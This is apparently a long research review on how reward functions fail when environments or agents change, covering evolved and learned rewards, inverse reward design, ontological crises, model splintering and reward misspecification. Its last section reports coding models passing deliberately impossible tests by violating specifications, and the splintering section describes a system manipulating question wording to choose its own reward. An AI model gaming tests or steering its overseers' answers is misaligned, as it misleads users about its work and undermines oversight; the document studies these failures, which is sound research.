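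No agent can gain fitness before step 10,000. After that, the fitness of agents with the best reward rises in almost a straight line, because they already know where the boxes are and how to open them. Agents whose reward copies fitness gain slowly at first because they have not yet learned that opening a box leads to food. They also tend to settle beside one box and wait for it to close. Agents with the best reward go back and forth between the two boxes and eat from both, which is more productive because the trip usually takes less time than the wait.

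The best reward in the step condition stays fixed while the environment changes. It works because food arrives at the same step in every life, so the search can pick a reward that suits both halves of the life. A designer who saw only the first half would find the agent busy with empty boxes and might conclude that the reward was faulty. The experiment is therefore evidence that a fixed reward can cope with change, as long as it was selected over many lives that included that same change.

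The two columns are weaker evidence that a different distribution requires a different reward, because each shows only the best of thousands of candidates. The runners-up may have been nearly as good in either condition.

Shaping rewards, a standard way of helping a learner, would be less useful here. A shaping reward is an extra reward designed not to change which policy is best. It has the same effect as giving the agent better initial estimates, which further learning gradually overwrites. Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping reward for handling boxes would help only if its effect lasted until food appeared.

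### Rewards that compensate for an agent's limits

Sorg (2011) concludes in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a thesis supervised by Singh and Lewis, that a designer gains from giving an agent a reward different from the designer's own only if the agent is bounded, meaning that some limit on its planning or learning stops it from maximising expected reward. For an agent without such limits, no other reward would improve on the designer's own.

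Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument about evolution from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. They argue that a creature that understood the world perfectly would do best if it wanted only to have as many descendants as possible, but that a creature without that understanding does better if it also values eating and sex for their own sake.

Limits on the agent can matter a great deal. In another of the 2010 experiments, an agent looks for a worm at the end of one of three short corridors. It can see the worm only when it reaches it, and after each meal a new worm appears in one of the other two corridors. The agent plans carefully, but with a model that treats its current observation as the complete state of the world, so it expects food in places where it has eaten before. The candidate rewards combine a payment for eating with a payment for novelty:

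$$r_A(s,a) = \beta_F\, \phi_F(s) + \beta_c \left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a,h)}\right)$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took action $a$ in state $s$.

| Reward | $\beta_F$ | $\beta_c$ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

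The agent whose reward exactly matched its designer's goal usually got stuck, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The best reward function gives 0.89 for an action the agent hasn't tried for ten steps, about six times the reward for eating. This keeps the agent moving from corridor to corridor despite its faulty model.

The reward for novelty depends on the agent's history, so the agent can receive different rewards for the same action in the same place at different times. This is useful when the environment changes. Sorg cites a reward that Sutton designed in 1990 for an agent that wrongly assumed its environment was stationary. The reward encouraged the agent to keep exploring, which gave it a chance to notice changes that its model ruled out.

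A reward that compensates for an agent's weakness can also become a poor proxy if the weakness disappears. Suppose the designer gives the forager a memory, so that it can work out which corridors might hold the worm. It could now find food efficiently, but its reward would still come mostly from novelty, so it would probably make detours to seek novelty. Because the formula includes $A$ as well as $P$, an upgrade to the agent can be a reason to revise the reward, even if the corridors and the designer's wishes stay the same.

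### A learned reward that anticipates change

An exhaustive search is practical for a reward with seven numbers but not for a neural network with thousands of weights. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, therefore trained a reward network by gradient ascent, on an objective with the same structure as before:

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T},\,\theta_0,\,\tau}\left[G^{\text{life}}(\tau)\right]$$

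The reward network has weights $\eta$. Each life begins with a new agent, whose policy has random initial weights $\theta_0$, and a task $\mathcal{T}$ drawn from a distribution of tasks. The agent learns only from the reward network's output, so the history of its life, $\tau$, depends on $\eta$. The discounted sum of the task's own rewards over the whole life, $G^{\text{life}}$, takes the place of fitness. After every five updates to the agent's policy, the method calculates how a small change in $\eta$ would have altered those updates and the return that followed, and adjusts $\eta$ accordingly. Another network estimates the return from the rest of the life, because tracing the effects through thousands of updates would take too much computation.

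Zheng and colleagues included a task whose rewards change during an agent's life. A 5-by-5 room contains three objects, and an episode ends when the agent reaches one of them or after ten steps. At the start, object A is worth 1, B is worth −0.5 and C is worth −1. The values of A and C swap every 250 episodes, so a life of 1,000 episodes contains three swaps. Agents with the learned reward recovered quickly after a swap. Agents that learned from the task's own rewards took longer, even with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

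The learned reward also helped the agent adapt faster when the objects' values swapped. A few episodes before the swap, the reward for visiting the object that was still the best turned negative, which made the agent's choices more random.

This works because the agent learns only from the actions it takes. If it goes to C in 1% of episodes, it needs about 100 episodes on average to discover that C has become valuable, but at 20% it needs about five. An episode that ends at the wrong object scores 2 less than one that ends at the right object, so the agent gains overall if it loses fewer good episodes by preparing before the swap than it saves afterwards.

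To prepare in this way, the reward network needs information about when a swap is due. Zheng and colleagues compared a network that receives the whole history of the agent's life with one that receives only the current step, and found that the history was crucial for good performance. The history marks the end of each episode, so the network can learn to estimate roughly how long ago the last swap took place. A step towards A in episode 100 can look exactly like one in episode 245, so a network that receives only the current step has to give both the same reward and can't discourage just the later one.

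The reward network did worse on this task when Zheng and colleagues trained it to maximise the return of single episodes instead of whole lives. A sacrifice before a swap increases the return only in later episodes, which a single-episode objective doesn't count.

However, the swaps followed the same regular schedule throughout training. The results are good evidence that a reward can encode a familiar pattern of change, but they don't show that it can cope with irregular swaps or other kinds of change. For example, B was never the best object. In a related task where B's value varied between −0.5 and 0, the learned reward discouraged visits to B throughout the agent's life. If B became valuable after training, a new agent with that reward would probably avoid it and not discover that its value had changed.

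The learned reward still worked after some changes to the environment's rules. Zheng and colleagues reversed the effects of the agent's movement actions, so that "left" moved it right. New agents could still learn from the reward because it scored changes of state, not actions. It also helped agents that could move diagonally and agents with a different learning algorithm. Two methods that passed on a ready-made policy instead of a reward did poorly after the reversal, although one had outperformed the learned reward before it because its agents did not have to learn from scratch. This favours rewards when the environment drifts, because a rule about what to achieve is likely to stay useful for longer than a rule about how to act, if people still want the same thing.

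### Updating the reward within a life

In the experiments so far, the search for a reward ends before the final agent starts acting. Sorg also developed an algorithm that keeps adjusting the agent's reward while the agent acts, using gradient ascent on the designer's reward. In several environments, agents with the adjusted reward did better than agents that used the designer's reward directly. But the method assumes that the designer's reward is correct, so if that reward has become outdated, further updates will only make the agent better at pursuing an outdated goal.

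*EvoRS* (2026) describes a reward system that scores a model's responses and can change during reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks. After every $N$ policy updates, the paper's framework examines how the system has scored recent responses and decides whether to revise the system. If so, it proposes several alternatives, compares their effects by replay and adopts one. A revision can change the criteria, how the system scores them or how it combines the scores. The reward stays fixed between reviews. Using the current model's responses makes sense because a flaw in the reward may appear only after training has changed what the model produces.

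### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

All the searches above need someone to specify a measure of success. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, removed that requirement. Their agents move around a two-dimensional space, gain energy by eating, and lose it by moving and simply by staying alive. Agents with more energy are more likely to reproduce. An agent of age $t$ with energy $e$ dies at a rate of

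$$\frac{0.01}{1 + 0.02\, \exp(0.2\, e)} + 2 \times 10^{-7} \exp(4 \times 10^{-6}\, t)$$

The fraction becomes smaller as the agent gains energy, and the other term grows with age. Each agent receives a reward of

$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\, n_t + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a_t|$$

where $n_t$ is the number of food items it has just eaten and $|a_t|$ is the strength of its movement. A child inherits its parent's two weights with random mutations, but it has to learn how to behave from scratch. No one calculates fitness in this simulation. Weights become common if agents that carry them leave more descendants.

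Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each, with reward weights that started near zero. The food weight became clearly positive in every run. The movement weight was slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy by discouraging movement, and strongly positive in two. A reward for moving may help newborn agents explore before they have found any food.

What evolved depended heavily on the environment. When Kanagawa and Doya kept the food supply the same but put the agents in a smaller area, each agent ate about 4.5 times as much per step, and the food weight stayed close to zero. Agents could apparently survive there almost regardless of their reward, so selection on the reward was weak. The result was similar when food always appeared near the centre.

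In another version, the food supply moved to the next corner each time the agents had eaten 1,000 items. The food weight now evolved as it had in the original environment, and the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. Agents found food at nearly the same rate as in the original environment, so greater scarcity is unlikely to explain the difference. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that uneven food makes learning more important and favours rewards that save energy.

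One simulation added a poor food worth a fifth of a normal item, and another added a poisonous food that reduced the agents' energy. The weight for normal food still became strongly positive. The weight for poor food ended up anywhere from negative to positive, and the weight for poison was positive in most runs, even though agents could tell the foods apart. Selection seems to have fixed the part of the reward on which survival depended most and let the rest drift. A population like this would be badly prepared if normal food ran out or the poison became stronger, because its weights for poor and poisonous food would be close to accidental.

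Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, extended the simulation to prey and predators that evolve together. The prey's reward included a weight for seeing a predator and one for seeing other prey. Prey often evolved a negative weight for predators, a simple form of fear. This weight was more negative when predators could catch prey more easily. But in two of the five runs with ordinary predators, most prey evolved a positive weight for predators along with a strong attraction to one another, and may have relied on grouping for protection.

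Rewards continued to replace one another within a single run. In one population, a lineage that stayed in groups coexisted for millions of steps with a lineage that fled from predators, until the second outnumbered the first. The value of each reward depended on what the other agents were doing, which kept changing. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that an evolving reward has no clear fixed point to converge on. The agents could also ruin their own environment. In one run, highly capable predators evolved a strong reward for eating, the number of prey collapsed, and the predators died out.

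Finally, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pits that took 10 units of energy from an agent that fell in, ten times what it gained from a piece of food. In all five runs where the population survived, the agents evolved an attraction to the pits, not a fear of them. Food tended to accumulate around the pits, and a well-fed agent could survive several falls, so going near a pit was worth the risk even though many agents died there. If the pits later became lethal, or food stopped collecting around them, the same attraction would be an evolutionary trap. The simulations don't include such a change. They compare populations that evolved under different conditions, so they show that the evolved reward depends on the environment, but not how long a population would take to replace a reward that had stopped working.

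## A robot that meets terrain its designer never saw

Engineers who write a reward function by hand fit it to particular environments. They try some reward values, watch the robot, and adjust the values until it behaves well. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) examines how a robot should interpret such a reward function in environments the engineers didn't tune it for.

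"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to cross lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a classifier to recognise them and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. Later the robot comes across lava. The classifier's training data contained no lava, so it labels the lava more or less arbitrarily. The robot receives whatever reward goes with that label and may well drive in.

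### Why the design work gives lava no value

Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$r(\xi; w) = w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $\phi(\xi)$ lists its features, such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses, and $w$ lists their weights. The training map contains no lava, so every trajectory on it has a lava count of zero. Alice could set the weight on lava to −1,000 or +1,000 and the robot would drive the same routes. She tunes the reward by watching those routes, so tuning on that map cannot correct the lava weight.

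Alice's preferences have not changed. She would have penalised lava if she had thought of it, so the case resembles the parcel chute, where the reward scored an action its designer never considered. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell imagined a company that builds a warehouse full of mock homes and hires roboticists to tune a household robot there. A bigger warehouse would leave fewer gaps, but in an open-ended environment some customer will eventually own something the warehouse lacked.

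### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design (IRD) treats Alice's weights as evidence about her true weights $w^*$, given that she chose them for the training environment $\tilde M$. The main assumption is that Alice is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in training scores well under her true reward.

The robot first works out how it would behave in $\tilde M$ under the written weights $\tilde w$, and records the average features of that behaviour, $\tilde\phi$. The likelihood that Alice would write $\tilde w$ is then

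$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)$$

The constant $\beta$ measures how good a designer Alice is. At $\beta = 0$ she picks rewards at random, and as $\beta$ grows she almost always picks one that produces the best behaviour available. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior, the robot's belief about the true weights after seeing the written ones:

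$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief. The normalising constant $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written. Without it, a candidate that assigns high reward to all behaviour would look well supported whatever Alice wrote.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to conversation. Someone who says that some of the apples are red usually implies that not all of them are, because otherwise they would have said "all". In IRD, the robot draws a similar inference from the rewards Alice didn't write, but only if they would have changed its behaviour in training. A penalty for lava would not have changed that behaviour, so its absence is no evidence that Alice is indifferent to lava.

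Singh and colleagues asked which reward suits an agent with limited abilities, whereas IRD assumes that the designer is limited. IRD is one of a family of models called assistance games, in which the objective is fixed but unknown to the robot.

### Two rewards that differ only on lava

Suppose the training map offers two routes to a target worth 10, one over 6 cells of dirt and one over 4 cells of grass. Alice's written reward charges 1 for each dirt cell, 2 for each grass cell and nothing for lava. The dirt route scores 4 and the grass route scores 2, so the robot takes the dirt. Now consider three candidates for her true reward:

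| Candidate | Cost of dirt | Cost of grass | Cost of lava | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lava is harmless | 1 | 2 | 0 | 47% |
| B: lava is dangerous | 1 | 2 | 12 | 47% |
| C: grass is as good as dirt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6% |

The last column assumes that $\beta = 1$, that the candidates have equal priors, and that Alice chose between a reward that produces the dirt route and one that produces the grass route. Under A or B, the dirt route is worth 4 and the grass route 2, so she would have picked the first reward with probability $e^4/(e^4 + e^2)$, or 0.88. Under C, the grass route is worth 6, and the probability falls to 0.12. Her choice of the first reward is therefore strong evidence against C, but it doesn't distinguish A from B.

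On a new map, the robot can reach the target by crossing 2 cells of dirt and 1 of lava, or by taking a detour across 9 cells of dirt.

| Route | Worth under A or C | Worth under B | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the lava | 8 | −4 | 2.4 | −4 |
| Detour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava. So does one that maximises the average over the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging is the same as planning with a single set of mean weights, which discards the uncertainty that the inference worked to produce. They therefore have the robot draw a sample of weights $w_i$ from the posterior and plan for the worst of them at each step:

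$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_i\, w_i^\top \phi(s_t)$$

This robot takes the detour. The researchers also tried finding a single worst case for the whole trajectory, but that was much less robust in a preliminary comparison, probably because one sampled reward then had to be pessimistic about every type of terrain at once.

Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point. Adding 100 to every trajectory's score under one candidate doesn't change their ranking, but it can stop that candidate from ever being the worst case. In the example, a robot that stays where it is scores 0 under all three candidates. An 11-cell detour would be worth −1, so the cautious robot would not set off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by measuring rewards against the robot's average behaviour in training, perhaps because their test maps looked much like the training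 map.

### Four tests in Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in a simulated grid that they call Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They counted how often a robot entered lava, and compared IRD with a robot that maximised the written reward. The four conditions differed in what the reward was based on:

| Condition | Basis of the written reward | Problem at test time |
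|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Indicators for dirt, grass, target and lava | The lava weight had no effect in training |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for dirt, grass and target | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other |
| Raw observations | A linear score of 50 measurements of each cell | Lava gets an arbitrary score |
| Classifier | A classifier that labels cells as dirt, grass or target | Lava gets one of the three labels |

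With indicators, the IRD robot reliably avoided lava in the side-effects condition. In the reward-hacking condition, it went much less often to the cells that one sensor misread as the target. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so a reward based on either would explain Alice's choice equally well. Because the robot plans for the worst case, it goes to a target that both sensors detect.

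The parcel robot could benefit in the same way. While 98% of dropped parcels arrive, fast dropping scores best under both a reward for drops and a reward for parcels received. Once thieves take 40% of the parcels, fast dropping scores 10 under the first reward but −2 under the second, while handing parcels over scores 6 under both. A cautious robot would switch to handing them over, provided that its features included whether a resident received the parcel.

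In the other two conditions, no feature marks lava. The intended values were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For raw observations, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of those terrains. The results essentially matched those with indicators. Lava produces different measurements from the other terrains, and some of the weights that fit Alice's training map happen to penalise those measurements, so the robot avoids lava. If lava had matched dirt on all 50 measurements, any choice of weights would have given both the same reward.

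The classifier condition was much harder for every method. A map contains several lava cells, so the classifier has a fair chance of labeling at least one as a target. IRD also did poorly because it worked from terrain that the classifier had already sorted into three categories.

These results are good evidence that the method makes a robot avoid unfamiliar terrain, but weaker evidence that it makes the robot useful, because a robot that never moved would also avoid lava. The designer was also simulated, and in the two conditions with indicators the researchers drew the written reward at random.

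### The costs of caution and the limits of inference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot which avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold. In the worked example, if the new terrain is lava, the literal robot has a proxy loss of 5 and the cautious one has none. If the new terrain is harmless paving, the cautious robot loses 7 on every trip and the literal one loses nothing. An environment that keeps producing new things will give a cautious robot more and more to avoid, so at some point somebody has to tell it which of them are safe.

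The inference also takes a lot of computation, because to calculate $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly, the robot has to solve a planning problem for every reward that Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of rewards. The other treats $\tilde\phi$ as behaviour that Alice demonstrated $\beta$ times and applies an existing method for inferring rewards from demonstrations. Both still require explicit planning, which is slow in a complex environment.

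A more basic limit is that the candidates must include something close to the true reward. If the robot saw each terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, a linear reward probably couldn't represent what Alice wants, and the posterior would settle on the wrong candidates. Hadfield-Menell described a related experiment on AXRP. A person repeatedly recommended one of ten actions to a robot, which could obey or use its own estimate of what the person wanted. Irrelevant extra features did little harm because the robot eventually ruled them out. When the researchers hid enough of the features that mattered, the robot was what he called "confidently wrong". It could disobey in the very first round, and it never really recovered.

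IRD also assumes that the true reward stays the same. If the parcel robot's designer tuned it when residents didn't mind night deliveries, the posterior will assign a low probability to residents disliking them. That probability will stay low after the residents change their minds, because nothing about a night delivery is unfamiliar to the robot.

### Asking the designer for more

The obvious remedy for excessive caution is to ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an assistant that buys flights. Alice wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She tunes the reward until the assistant picks the best flight, a $7 nonstop, and doesn't notice that she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights. Plain IRD can't infer how much she dislikes overnight flights, because her reward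 shows only that the nonstop flight is best.

In the active version, Alice chooses between two reward functions, one that would lead to a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her answer shows how she trades price against sleep. In simulations, small random questions led to better results in new environments than plain IRD after as few as five answers, and questions chosen to be informative did better still. However, the simulated designer's answers followed the same formula the method uses to interpret them, and a real person's might not.

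Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment, then multiply the likelihoods to infer one reward that explains them all. In one study, 30 participants tuned rewards for five grid maps, and in a second, participants tuned them for a seven-jointed robot arm. Over the two studies, designing rewards separately took 51.4% less time than designing one reward for all the environments, and led to 69.8% less regret (the value lost compared with the best behaviour) in new environments. In the grid study, the researchers showed participants the correct route and asked them to reproduce it, so the participants didn't have to work out what they wanted.

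This approach suggests an easy way to update a reward. A designer who learns about lava could write a reward for one map that contains lava and add it to the existing evidence, without retuning anything else. But Ratner and colleagues plan with the average reward, so their robot would not be especially careful before the designer added that reward.

There is little evidence that any of this works in larger systems. Rohin Shah, who worked on the active version, wrote in a comment on Armstrong's *Immobile AI makes a move* (2021) that at least one project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI had tried to scale up IRD, but it "proved challenging to get working". Adam Gleave replied that the useful part is an explicit distribution over possible rewards, which other methods of learning from people can also provide. A later project, *Risk Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, used the approach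 partly because it was practical to test in simulation.

### When the terms of the reward lose their meaning

Lava is new to Alice's world, but the word "grass" in the reward function still refers to grass. A harder problem arises when an agent revises its model of the world and the terms of its reward no longer refer to anything in the new model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists and how those things behave.

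In his example, an agent that learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. Its predictions improve, but it can no longer calculate its reward.

De Blanc's solution is to translate the new model's states into the old model's states and score the translations. If $U$ scores the states of the old ontology $O_0$, and $\phi$ maps each state of the new ontology $O_1$ to a probability distribution over old states, then $U \circ \phi$ scores the new ones. (This $\phi$ has nothing to do with the features in IRD.) A second map, written $\phi^{-1}$, goes the other way, although it need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other:

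$$\phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x, \qquad A_0\, \phi \approx A_1$$

$T^x$ is the transition matrix for action $x$, and $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The first condition means one can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. The second means both models predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc adds the same conditions in the other direction and searches for the maps with the smallest total error.

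He tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. Its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The corridor turns out to have five cells. In the best of ten searches, the end cells mapped to the old end cells, the second and fourth mapped to the old second and third, and the middle cell mapped to the old second and third with a probability of about half each. The translated goal gives 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other cell, which is the desired result.

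Suppose the designer had instead wanted the agent in the third of the four cells. That cell was both third from the left and next to the right-hand end, but in the longer corridor these are two different cells. De Blanc's map gives 1 to the cell next to the end and about 0.5 to the third from the left. If the designer cared about the distance from the left, the agent will go to the wrong place. The map depends only on the structure of the two models, and neither model includes the designer's reason for choosing the cell.

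De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. Defining the reward by what the agent perceives would avoid the problem, since its possible perceptions don't change when its model does. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world outside, and an agent with such a reward may manipulate the signal instead. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes writing specifications that pick out the relevant objects in whatever model the agent learns. This keeps the reward tied to the world, but a specification could match several things in a later model, or nothing.

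### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, treats new terrain and new physics as versions of one problem, which he calls model splintering. Asked in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) whether his ideas apply to a robot that merely goes somewhere new, he said such cases lie on a continuum with changes of ontology.

*Reward splintering for AI design* illustrates the idea with happiness, a word for a bundle of features that usually occur together, such as smiling, a sense of well-being and saying that one is happy. Suppose an AI system talks to people, who then click to say whether they are happy with the conversation. In the training data, a happy click earns a reward of 1. The system later starts to track smiles as well, and finds that they match the reward almost perfectly. At this stage it makes no difference whether the reward is about clicks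 or smiles. The reward splinters when smiles and happy clicks stop matching, for example because smiling people leave before the survey and bored people click at random.

The post offers a way to measure this. Each candidate reward $r$ gets a weight $f(r)$, which is larger if $r$ is simple and fits the training data. If $m(r)$ is the most that any policy can achieve under $r$, the amount of splintering is

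$$\sum_r f(r)\, m(r) - m\left(\sum_r f(r)\, r\right)$$

If clicks and smiles each have a weight of ½ and one policy achieves 0.9 on both, the measure is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If instead the best policy for clicks scores 0.9 on clicks and 0.3 on smiles, the best policy for smiles does the reverse, and no policy averages more than 0.6, the measure rises to 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Like proxy loss, the measure is unaffected by disagreements between rewards that don't change which policy is best.

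Splintering can also happen without a new feature. The post describes a hypothetical system trained to make people happy and to enforce the law, but only in situations that involved one or the other. The training data don't determine what it should do when the two conflict. The system can also cause the problem itself if it becomes powerful enough to change the laws it is supposed to enforce.

Armstrong's *Immobile AI makes a move* proposes an experiment in which an agent that can't move or turn its head learns to use a laser to push black cubes to the bottom right of its field of view, where another agent collects them. The researchers then let it walk around, with no further training on its reward. It could return to its old position and carry on as before, or it could turn its head so that a cube appears to move down and to the right. Both behaviours fit everything it learned, but only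 the first helps to move cubes. The experiment would test whether an agent can generate both interpretations of its reward and whether it needs human help to choose between them.

The proposed responses to splintering, much as in IRD, are for the system to act cautiously and ask people for more information. But a capable system may be able to predict that people would endorse different rewards depending on how a question is worded. By choosing the wording, it would in effect choose its own reward. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests training the system on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but concedes that a sufficiently capable system could steer that training too.

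People may also have no settled answer. According to the post, whether someone who can't form new memories can be truly happy is a judgement call. The answer matters more when defining a reward than when defining a word, because a system that classifies such people as not truly happy would be free to sacrifice their well-being to other goals.

A commenter on the post doubts that splintering requires a change in the environment. The commenter argues that a reward never lines up perfectly with the features a system learns, and that something can match a desirable feature by 84% and an undesirable one by 52% even in ordinary conditions. If so, splintering is partly a new name for everyday ambiguity, although change can still make it worse. In slides for the Topos Institute, Armstrong lists weaknesses in his own mathematical treatment, including that it doesn't integrate features well and that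 transitions between models, which a designer would most need the theory to explain, are hard to understand.

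## Coding agents scored by fixed tests

Lava reached Alice's robot from outside, but new options can also come from the agent's own skill. If the parcel chute had been in the building from the start, but its hatch was too stiff for the first robot to open, that robot would drop parcels outside doors and have a proxy loss of zero. A stronger robot with the same reward, building and residents would use the chute and have a proxy loss of 69.4.

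Let $\Pi_c$ be the set of policies that an agent of capability $c$ can find, and $\hat{\pi}_c$ the one with the highest proxy score. Compared with the best that this agent could have done, the loss is

$$L(c) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_c} V^{\pi}(R) - V^{\hat{\pi}_c}(R)$$

If a more capable agent can still do everything a weaker one can, $\Pi_c$ never shrinks as capability increases. The best proxy score then never falls, because the previously chosen policy is still available. But the worth of the chosen policy can fall suddenly, since a new policy needs only a slightly higher proxy score to replace the previous one.

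Coding agents, which are language models that write and edit software, are a good place to look for this effect. Developers usually score the agents' work with tests, short programs that run the code and check what it does. The results serve as benchmarks for comparing models and as rewards in training. The first systematic study of the effect, however, used simpler agents.

### Abrupt shifts as agents grow

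Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and judged them by a separate true reward. They mostly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They describe this as varying optimisation power, the range of policies the agent can effectively search ($\Pi_c$ in the formula).

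In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the agent drives some of them. The true reward favours short commutes, while one proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with large networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which can increase the proxy reward. Suppose 20 cars on the highway drive at 25 metres per second if another car merges and at 30 if it doesn't. Keeping that car on the ramp raises the average speed of all 21 from 25 to 28.6, but the stopped car never finishes its commute.

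The true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. In four of the five, it fell abruptly at some network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. These drops were hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller agent, but each detector did at best slightly better than chance on at least one task.

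Whether some of these results count as failures depends on what one counts as the true reward. For insulin, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost to a patient who is short of money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $0.32 a unit and $1,350 for an emergency visit, 4,200 extra units save money only if they prevent a visit. Many people would consider health risk the better objective anyway. The traffic result is less disputable, since no commuter wants to wait on a ramp indefinitely.

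The other four proxies did no harm as networks grew. In Riverraid, a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible also led to higher game scores, because agents with larger networks flew better. So capability does not spoil every proxy, but network size is only one kind of capability. Under another of the four, a Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

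A designer could easily have approved the proxies that failed, because in most cases they were positively correlated with the true reward, even in the behaviour of the fully trained agents. A positive correlation is not enough because it describes typical behaviour, and an agent looks for the behaviour with the highest proxy score, which may be very unusual.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

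With coding agents, it is harder to separate a real solution from one that merely passes the tests, because both get the same score. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. It takes 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software projects) and 103 from LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming problems), and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. In one version a single test requires a wrong answer, and in the other two tests require incompatible answers. The models were told to follow the instructions and to stop and report any flawed test, so a pass always means that the model violated the specification.

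On the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% and its o3 passed 39%. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48%. On the SWE-bench tasks with incompatible tests, GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and o3 passed between 49% and 54%. Models passed a much smaller share of the LiveCodeBench tasks, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one wrong test.

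Zhong and colleagues report that more capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Other benchmarks found the opposite trend. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less cheating among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, with the caution that its set of problems was fixed. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on tests the agent can see and tests it can't. A larger $\Pi_c$ contains better honest solutions as well as better ways to cheat, so the trend can go either way on tasks that have an honest solution. ImpossibleBench removes the honest solutions, so it measures only the model's willingness and ability to cheat.

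How often a model cheats depends heavily on what people tell it. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with incompatible tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. On the SWE-bench version, similar changes to the wording only reduced its rate from 66% to 54%. Adding an explicit option to hand the task to a human cut GPT-5's rate there from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it helped much less with Opus 4.1. The tests were equally wrong in every condition, so these reductions came from telling the model more about what its users wanted.

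In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (August 2026), Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran newer models on ImpossibleBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 passed between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks. The pass rate varies so much with the prompt that the apparent large increase since 2025 is unreliable. The same four models cheated on at most 2% of EvilGenie's problems.

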